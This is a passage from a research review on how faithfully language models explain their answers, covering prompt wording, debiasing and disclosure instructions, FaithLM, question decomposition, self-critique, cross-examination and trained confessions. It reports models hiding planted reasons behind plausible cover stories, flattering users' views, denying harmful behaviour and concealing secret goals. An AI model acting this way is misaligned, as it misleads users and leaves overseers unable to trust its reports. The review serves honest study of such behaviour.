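Herrewijnen and colleagues think that sensitivity to wording undermines the faithfulness tests. They start from the assumption, which Jacovi and Goldberg identified in 2020, that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. A researcher who relies on this assumption and sees a small edit change the answer will conclude that the reasoning changed too, and will expect the explanation to reflect the edit.

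Two inputs that look almost identical to a person can get different answers from a language model. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which changing the spacing, capital letters or punctuation had this effect, and note that removing a comma can be enough. Adding "Please answer this question" can also make a model less accurate. They conclude that researchers should measure prompt sensitivity separately instead of assuming that similar inputs are equivalent.

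Average results so far are fairly reassuring because they changed little with wording or role, but many individual explanations can change while the average stays stable. NSG barely differed between roles, and the self-consistency results barely differed between "you" and "a human". In the study of houses and incomes, the models' edits failed in the same way under 20 rewordings of each prompt. But in the study of database records, Claude's rankings of the fields from two prompts agreed only a little more often than chance, although the two prompts had similar average faithfulness scores.

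The objection is more serious for tests that insert words, because so few insertions change the answer. On ComVE, about 14 in 1,000 insertions changed Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's answer. If a stray comma in the same places would have changed 7 in 1,000 (an invented figure), up to half of the changes might have had nothing to do with the inserted word's meaning. The test would still count an explanation as unfaithful for leaving the word out, even though the word's meaning may have played no part in the model's answer.

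Researchers could check whether a word itself changes the model's answer by making a meaningless edit at the same place and asking the question again. If that edit changes the answer as often as the word does, the explanation's failure to mention the word is only weak evidence that the explanation is unfaithful.

This problem affects planted cues less because they push the answer in a known direction. A stray comma might also make the model switch answers, but there is no particular reason for it to favour the answer the cue suggests.

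Even when a trivial edit changes the answer, the explanation can mislead. If a comma is enough to reverse an answer, the model was close to undecided, and a reader should know that. Mayne and colleagues argue that a perfectly faithful model would mention this uncertainty in its explanations, but they report never seeing this. Asking the model to rate its confidence may help readers a little in deciding which explanations to rely on. In their initial experiments, explanations tended to be more useful to observers when the model stated higher confidence.

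### Telling the model to ignore or disclose an influence

A prompter who suspects a bad influence on the model's answer can give a debiasing instruction, which tells the model to ignore the influence, or a disclosure instruction, which tells the model to report it. The first, which Turpin and colleagues used in 2023, is meant to change the answer, while the second is meant to change only the explanation.

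Debiasing makes faithfulness scores hard to compare. Suppose a cue changes 100 answers and the model mentions it in 30 of the explanations. A debiasing instruction then prevents 60 of the changes, including 25 where the model had mentioned the cue, perhaps because the model can more easily resist a cue it has detected. Of the 40 answers that still change, 5 have explanations that mention the cue. The disclosure rate has fallen from 30% to 12.5%, even though no explanation got worse and the user is better off because the cue affects fewer answers.

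A disclosure instruction can distort the score in the other direction. In this invented example, a hint accompanies 100 questions and changes the answer to half of them:

| | No disclosure instruction | Disclosure instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Hint changed the answer, explanation mentions it | 10 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Hint made no difference, explanation mentions it | 2 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| phi-CCT | 0.25 | 0.14 |

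Among the changed answers, the share of explanations that mention the hint rises from 20% to 90%. But the phi-CCT falls, because the model now mentions most hints whether or not they changed the answer.

The model may also be unable to comply. *Thought Branches* (2025) considers several ways a hint could affect a chain of thought. It might lead to an obviously illogical step, or it might slightly bias one sentence after another, with the effects accumulating mostly unmentioned. In the second case, no single step would show the model that the hint had decided its answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. If so, more frequent mentions of the hint don't necessarily mean that the explanations are more faithful.

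Models also disclose some influences more readily than others. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted reasoning into models' traces. The insertions reliably changed the output, but the models seldom mentioned them. Qwen3-235B disclosed only 17.9% of the hints that the paper classed as extreme, and substantially more of the plausible ones. Qwen3-8B almost never disclosed either kind. A disclosure instruction that works for harmless hints may therefore fail for the ones an overseer cares about most.

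The same study shows that the position of a hint affects how a model describes it. When a hint to leave out Lincoln was in the user's message, the model wrote that the user wanted Lincoln excluded. When the hint was in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the model referred to it as something in the assistant's own thinking. A request to report "what the user told you" could therefore miss a hint in the system prompt.

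Cheah and colleagues asked the model more directly, with a yes-or-no question, whether the inserted random word or hint had changed its decision. The table shows the correlation between the models' replies and the truth before any training.

| Insertion | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Random word | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Hint about the answer | 0.04 | 0.03 |

Asking these two models outright about a suspected influence was almost useless. Both are small, and larger models may do better. But when users ask a follow-up question to uncover a hidden influence, a confident "no" may tell them hardly anything.

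### Having a model rewrite the request

A prompter can have a language model propose new wordings and keep those that score well, instead of trying a few by hand. *FaithLM* (2024) describes a method for doing this, and Chuang and colleagues published a revised version of it in *FaithLM* (2026).

The method needs a score for each explanation. It gets one by adding a statement with the opposite meaning to the question and seeing whether the answer changes. In the 2024 paper's example, the question is whether the positive poles of two magnets can pull each other closer. The model answers no, and the explanation is that similar poles push each other away. The researchers add the statement that similar poles pull each other closer and ask again. The model now answers yes, so the explanation counts as faithful. In symbols:

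Fidelity = f(X) − f(X | ¬E)

Here f(X) is the model's support for its original answer to question X, and f(X | ¬E) is its support for that answer when the question is given with the opposite of explanation E. The reported scores are the share of answers that change.

The search for a better request then works as follows:

1. Start with a request that a person has written.
2. Use it to get explanations of the answers to a small set of questions.
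3. Have a language model write the opposite of each explanation.
4. Put each opposite statement into the prompt with its question and see whether the answer flips.
5. Average the results to get a score for the request.
6. Show a language model the requests tried so far with their scores, and have it write a different one that should score higher.
7. Repeat from step 2, and keep the request with the highest score.

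The 2024 paper lists sample requests with their scores. "Please provide objective explanations of why model generates the answers" scored 0.21, while a request for a concise, objective account of "only the key reasoning or assumptions" that probably led to the response scored 0.53.

The full starting request asked the writer of the explanation to say why the model had given its answer, right or wrong, without answering the question or suggesting improvements. After the search on COPA, a dataset about causes and effects, the request asked for a concise account of the key reasoning or assumptions, without repeating the question or judging the answer.

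The paper reports that the revised requests beat the original on new test questions from all three of its datasets. They also kept an advantage on similar datasets without further changes. Testing on new questions matters because the search used only 15 or 30 questions per round (the paper gives both numbers). With 30 questions, a score near 0.5 is uncertain by about 0.18 in either direction, so the search can easily favour a request that scored well by chance.

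In most of these experiments, one model explained another's answers. GPT-3.5 or Claude 2 wrote explanations for answers from Vicuna-7B or Phi-2, which are much smaller models. The explaining model had no access to how the answer was produced, so it could only infer possible reasons from the question and answer. One published request came from a search in which GPT-3.5 explained its own answers, but the main results show how well a request helps one model explain another's answers.

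### What the search rewards

A high score on the FaithLM test shows that the explanation's content is relevant to the question, but not that it determined the original answer. Suppose a model answered no to the magnet question only because a professor's opinion favored that answer. An explanation about similar poles, which someone could write knowing physics but nothing about the model, would still pass if the false statement about magnetism led the model to change its answer.

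The opposite statement can also reveal that the answer was wrong. One question in the 2024 paper is about what a child felt after testing electricity. The model chose "cause fire", and the explanation was that it had wrongly linked testing electricity with starting a fire. The opposite statement began by saying that the model had correctly predicted no fire. Reading this gives the model a reason to abandon "cause fire", whatever its reason for choosing it.

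Chuang and colleagues report a theoretical analysis supporting the score, which they call a sound estimator of faithfulness. They also report that the method's explanations agree more closely with human reasons. But closer agreement makes the explanations more plausible, and we would expect it if the search favoured good arguments about the subject over accurate reports about the model.

All three published requests that the search produced ask for brevity, which the starting request didn't mention. A short explanation with one clear claim is easier to turn into its opposite than a long one with several, so part of the gain may come from length. The requests also conflict with each other. The one for COPA asks for the model's assumptions, while the one for ECQA, the common-sense dataset, tells the writer to make none. The ECQA request also contains a leftover remark, "I tried distilling this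 down to", in which the model comments on its own draft. If such a request scores well, its exact wording can't have mattered much.

FaithLM can also keep the request fixed and revise the explanation of a single answer. In one example, the answer to a question about apple trees is "farmland". The explanation that apple trees are probably abundant there scores 0, while the one that they need open space and fertile soil scores 1. The method writes new explanations until one makes the answer change or it has tried 20 times.

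On a set of medical exam questions, this search raised the score to 0.96, compared with 0.70 for a method that wrote only one explanation. The comparison favors the search, because the search stops at the first explanation that passes the test. If every attempt had an independent 70% chance of passing, three attempts would reach 97% with no improvement in the explanations. Attempts at the same question aren't independent, so the search may well do more than retry, but a fair comparison would give the simpler method the same number of tries or score the final explanations on a different test.

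### Changing the model instead of the prompt

Cheah and colleagues changed the model's weights rather than the request, using reinforcement learning with the reward for accurate disclosure described earlier. The model wrote 16 explanations for each prompt, and training made those with higher rewards more likely.

With prompting alone, the phi-CCT was close to zero. After training, it reached 0.664 for Llama and 0.607 for Qwen when the insertions were hints, and as high as 0.691 on held-out datasets. The paper reports the same two scores for hints in a separate experiment on yes-or-no questions, so one pair may be a mistake, but the scores for random words also rose substantially.

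That separate experiment trained the models to answer the direct question of whether an insertion had changed their decision. For random words, the correlation rose to 0.54 for Llama and 0.55 for Qwen. But when asked to explain their answers, the same models struggled to mention the influences they could now detect, and often wrote that the word had no effect on their decision. A model's response to an open request for an explanation can therefore leave out an influence that the model can report when asked about it specifically.

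The wording of the request could matter a lot for a model that can tell which insertions changed its answer. Before training, however, replies to the direct question were almost random. If a model lacks this information, training can supply it but a better request can't.

Cheah and colleagues compared the trained models with the same models under an ordinary request, so their results don't show how well prompting can do at its best. The best request that a search could find might have scored well above zero. FaithLM's results don't settle this, because its score measures something different. Researchers could test it by running the same kind of search with the phi-CCT as the score.

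They would also have to test the winning request on a new kind of influence. When Cheah and colleagues trained Llama on random words and tested it on hints, the phi-CCT was only 0.178. Training on hints didn't help with random words, and Qwen showed no comparable transfer in either direction. A request chosen for its score on random words might be just as narrow, and the resulting explanations could mention stray adverbs but still omit the teacher's opinion.

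## Asking in several steps

A prompter can also spread a request over several messages. The six-step prompt for self-generated counterfactuals put all its steps in one message, and the model didn't always carry them out. With separate messages, software can enforce each step and control what the model sees at that step. That control can affect faithfulness, because text left out of the context can't influence what the model writes.

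### Splitting the question into subquestions

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) had a model break a question into easier ones before answering it. To determine whether The Shins formed before Paramore, the model generated questions about when each band formed, answered 1996 and 2004, and concluded that The Shins came first.

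In the simpler variant, the model writes the subquestions and their answers in a single context, with the original question in view throughout. The other variant, factored decomposition, uses separate contexts:

1. The model reads the original question and lists subquestions, some of which may refer to the answers to others.
2. The model answers each subquestion that doesn't depend on another one. It does this in a new context, without the original question.
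3. The model reads these answers, fills them into the remaining subquestions and drops any it no longer needs.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the model signals that it has enough information.
5. The model reads the original question again, together with all the subquestions and their answers, and gives its final answer.

Step 2 is meant to keep out anything in the original question that could bias the reasoning, such as a user's remark about which answer they favour.

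The researchers tested one model, built on the same base as Claude 1.3, on 1,200 multiple-choice questions. Following Lanham and colleagues, they cut the reasoning short or put a mistake in it and checked whether the answer changed. They also added two cues: a wrong answer suggested by the user, and solved examples in which the correct option was always A.

| Measure | Answer only | Chain of thought | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
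|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.7% | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to shortened reasoning | – | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by a mistake in the reasoning | – | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy when the user suggests a wrong answer (points) | −16.6 | −21.3 | −29.1 | −9.2 |
| Change in accuracy when every example's answer is A (points) | −7.1 | −1.2 | −2.8 | +2.1 |

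The score for shortened reasoning is roughly the average percentage of answers that change when the model sees only part of its reasoning. On this measure and the one below it, the answers depended most on the written text when the model used separate contexts, which is evidence of causal faithfulness. The dependence was still incomplete. Radhakrishnan and colleagues judged that over two-thirds of the altered reasoning contained mistakes that should almost certainly have changed the answer, but about half that share of answers changed.

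In the tests with suggested answers, as with a debiasing instruction, a smaller loss of accuracy means that the suggestion changed fewer answers, not that the model disclosed it more often. The researchers nevertheless treat a smaller loss as a sign of more faithful reasoning, because they never saw the model mention the suggestion. The loss was largest when the model wrote its subquestions in one context, so using subquestions does not by itself protect against the suggestion.

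Another test shows that separate contexts can reduce bias by accident. Users described their views and then asked a related question about philosophy, politics or language technology. An unbiased model would disagree with them about half the time. The model disagreed in 14.7% of cases with separate contexts and 4.7% with a chain of thought. But it openly reasoned about what the user would want to hear. It was probably less successful at this with separate contexts because its subquestions left out information about the user. Radhakrishnan and colleagues therefore don't count this result as clear evidence of faithfulness.

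Some poorly written subquestions made no sense without the original question, and the model sometimes repeated them instead of fixing them. In other cases, the subanswers supported more than one option and the model picked one without discussing the conflict, so its reasoning left out the decisive step. Answering subquestions in separate contexts kept only about a third of the accuracy that a chain of thought added.

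Later experiments with newer models tested ordinary written reasoning rather than decomposition. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), which covers 16 models, general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus scored below 18% for necessity on sentiment and maths questions. Necessity measures whether the answer needs the individual steps. Some models trained to reason with reinforcement learning relied more on their steps. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment in which three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts, although the experiment tested only one kind of cue.

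Decomposition could therefore still help general-purpose models. With a reasoning model, the last step could undo the benefit, because the model is given the original question again and might solve it from scratch in its reasoning trace without using the subanswers.

### Having the model criticise and rewrite its explanation

Wang and Atanasova (2025), in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, left the answer alone and tried to improve the explanation. The model answered in one request and explained in the next. It then received feedback and rewrote the explanation, for up to three rounds. The researchers compared four kinds of feedback:

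- **Written critique:** The model reads its explanation, judges whether it "accurately reflects your actual reasoning", and describes what to add or correct. It writes a new critique in each round.
- **The model's own word list:** The model ranks the words in the question by how much they helped it choose, and the software keeps the top five.
- **Attention:** The software picks the five words that received the most weight in the network's last layer while the model wrote its answer.
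- **Integrated gradients:** The software picks five words by moving in small steps from a neutral input to the real one and adding up each word's effect on the answer.

The last two need access to the network's internal values, so they don't work with most proprietary models. For all three word lists, the model was prompted to rewrite its explanation to include the words, ideally without making it much longer.

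Wang and Atanasova tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on ComVE, ECQA and e-SNLI, using the word-insertion test. The table shows the average share of answer-changing insertions that the explanations left out.

| Feedback | Before revision | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written critique | 54.8% | 50.6% | 48.6% | 47.6% |
| Model's own word list | 54.8% | 39.0% | 37.5% | 37.2% |
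| Attention | 54.8% | 38.5% | 36.6% | 36.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 54.8% | 38.8% | 36.8% | 36.3% |

The model answered before it received any feedback, so every figure in the table is based on the same answers and the same insertions. Most comparisons between prompts lack this advantage.

Written critique helped least. The researchers also tested a baseline without critique, in which each model wrote 20 explanations and they chose the most typical one. This already lowered omissions to 49.7%. Nearly all the benefit of the word lists came in the first round, probably because the model received the same five words every time. On ECQA, some results got slightly worse in later rounds. With its own word list, Mistral's omissions rose from 40.6% after one round to 43.1% after three.

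The explanations grew longer with each round, but length alone can't account for the improvement. Explanations produced with written critique were much longer than those produced with the word lists, yet omitted more of the influential words.

The word lists may simply have made the models mention more of the question, which is harder to rule out. Wang and Atanasova ran the test on insertions that had changed the answer, and do not report how often the models mentioned the others. If one insertion in ten changes the answer, and the revision raised mentions of uninfluential words from 20% to 35% (invented figures), the phi-CCT would be no higher than before.

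This concern is serious when questions are short. In the earlier example from ComVE, the two sentences about a pig and a "stake" contain only nine different words once "undamaged" is inserted. Five words picked at random would include "undamaged" more than half the time, and the model would then be told to mention it. In a smaller experiment, omissions kept falling as the researchers lengthened the list from one word to nine, as we would expect if the models were just mentioning more words.

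The researchers suggest that the models can identify the important words themselves, because the models' own lists worked almost as well as those from the network's internal values. But the results would also be similar if the lists' accuracy hardly mattered. Cheah and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to doubt that ability, since Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models tested here, could not determine whether an inserted word had changed its decision. Giving the models five random words as feedback would show how much the choice of words matters.

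*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes later extensions of this approach. In some, models revise their explanations using other signals. Another feeds importance scores directly into the model's attention mechanism while it writes.

### Asking follow-up questions about the explanation

A lawyer may question a witness about details of their story to see whether it holds together. Villa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Examiner*, automated something similar for language models:

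1. Software breaks the original question and the model's explanation into short statements with a subject, a verb phrase and an object.
2. It looks for statements that mention an answer option or connect with each other.
3. A language model turns them into a yes-or-no question, and the software works out which reply would agree with the explanation.
4. The original model answers the new question, and the software compares its reply with the expected one.

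In one example, a Jewish person donates items for a charity auction while a Sikh person hands out flyers, and the model has to say who is giving. The model wrote that the Jewish person was giving items and the Sikh person was giving information, then chose the Sikh person. One follow-up question was whether donating items implies that the Jewish person is giving items, and the expected answer was yes.

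The experiment tested only the follow-up questions. Annotators rated questions about 20 explanations, all from one older model, Flan-UL2. A question got top marks if it could reveal a contradiction and came with the correct expected reply. The best version of the system wrote two questions per explanation, and 45% of them (about 18 of 40) got top marks. In another 30% of cases, it failed to produce a usable question. When a language model wrote the questions without the first two steps, 38.3% got top marks.

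Villa and colleagues state that consistency is no substitute for faithfulness. Suppose a model picked the Sikh person because of an association with that religion, but explained its choice by saying that handing out flyers is a form of giving. If asked whether handing out flyers is giving, it could consistently say yes, even though the flyers did not affect its choice. Swapping the two people's religions would test the explanation better, because if the flyers were the real reason, the model should still choose the person handing them out.

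Inconsistent replies don't prove that the original explanation was unfaithful. A model may answer differently by chance or because the wording changed. It may also have relied on a claim in one context that it rejects in another, in which case the original explanation was accurate.

An observer can provide a stronger check. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a judge model predicts the reply to a follow-up question, first without the explanation and then with it, as in the NSG experiments.

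Researchers can also insert a reason into a model's reasoning and then ask follow-up questions. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, for example, researchers inserted reasoning that gave models a reason to leave Einstein out of a list of the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. The reason was either extreme (hatred of humans) or plausible (pseudo-scientific groups have misused his name). They then asked, "Why didn't you mention Einstein in your list?"

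DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the planted reason in 5.1% of its replies when the reason was extreme and 35.3% when it was plausible. Qwen3-235B disclosed plausible reasons 70.9% of the time, but the rate ranged from 16% to 99% depending on the list it had to write. When the models didn't disclose the planted reason, they often gave respectable reasons instead, such as wanting to cover a range of fields, and consistency checks could fail to catch these replies however many were run.

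DeepSeek-R1's rates may be too low. There are as many follow-up replies as lists with a planted reason, which suggests that the researchers also asked about lists that still included the item. DeepSeek-R1 kept the item in 44% of the lists with a plausible reason, so it had no omission to explain in those cases.

### Asking for a separate report after the answer

An explanation usually has to justify the answer as well as report how the model reached it, but a separate report can leave out the justification. Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained models to write such a report, which they call a confession. According to the summary of their work in *Split Personality Training* (2026), the reward for an honest confession didn't depend on how well the model had done the task, and the confessions rarely missed misbehaviour. A model trained this way can admit that it took a forbidden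 shortcut without losing its reward for a good answer.

Confessions combine a second request with training, so their success doesn't show what users would get by sending the same request to an ordinary model. The Einstein experiment suggests they might get very little. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports similar results for questions about a model's general behaviour. When researchers described a type of situation and asked models how they would act, the models' answers had an average correlation of only 0.04 with their actual behaviour. The correlation rose to 0.22 when the models had to compare two situations. Models also understated their harmful behaviour, and on two of the tests they denied it almost every time.

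The wording of the second request can help make the answer more honest. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) found that prompts encouraging honesty were among the best techniques they tried on models that lie, along with training on general examples of honest behaviour.

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) isolated the effect of training by asking GPT-4.1 the same questions before and after they trained it. They used 770 short conversations in which the assistant answered a factual question, correctly in half of them, and then said truthfully whether its answer was correct. None of these conversations involved a hidden goal.

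The researchers then gave the model longer tasks. In some, its instructions included a second goal to keep secret from the user, such as booking only one airline's flights despite the cost. Afterwards they asked whether it had a hidden goal and scored its replies with F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 combines precision, the share of admissions that were true, and recall, the share of hidden goals that the model admitted. The untrained model never admitted a hidden goal, so its F1 was 0. After training, F1 was 0.98, and the model wrongly claimed to have a hidden goal in at most 1% of cases.

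The trained model also revealed more when the researchers began with a multiple-choice question and gradually moved to open ones. Starting with an open question led to more denials.

This is strong evidence that training can make a model more willing to report something, but the comparison exaggerates the benefit for ordinary use. The untrained model was following an instruction to conceal the goal, and might have admitted it without that instruction. The test scored whether the model reported the goal, regardless of whether it had carried it out. The goal was also written in the model's context. Reporting which of several facts determined an answer is harder, because the context doesn't contain that information. Cheah and colleagues' training improved replies about inserted words, but only to a correlation of about 0.55.

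Training for honest reports can also change the answers, because it usually alters the weights that produce them. Li and colleagues even trained their model to give wrong answers to half of the factual questions, so that it would have mistakes to report. *Split Personality Training* describes a way to avoid changing the answers by training only a small set of added weights, which the software switches off while the model answers and on for the report.

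### Cost, effect on the answer and evidence

The procedures differ in how many calls to a model they add and in whether they can change the answer:

| Procedure | Extra calls | Effect on the answer | Evidence of more faithful explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subquestions in separate contexts | Four for the question about The Shins, more for harder ones | Changes how the model reaches it, and lowers accuracy compared with a chain of thought | Answers depend more on the written text, in one model from 2023 |
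| Written critique | Two per round | None | Slightly fewer omissions in four small models |
| Model's own word list | One for the list and one per round | None | Far fewer omissions, but possibly more needless mentions |
| Follow-up questions | One per question, plus those needed to write it | None | None, because the test covers only the quality of the questions |
| Separate report without training | One | None | Weak, since models often leave out planted reasons |
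| Separate report with training | One, after the training | Possible if training alters the weights that produce the answer | Strong for hidden instructions, moderate for inserted words |

"None" applies only if the first message doesn't already announce that a critique or a report will follow.
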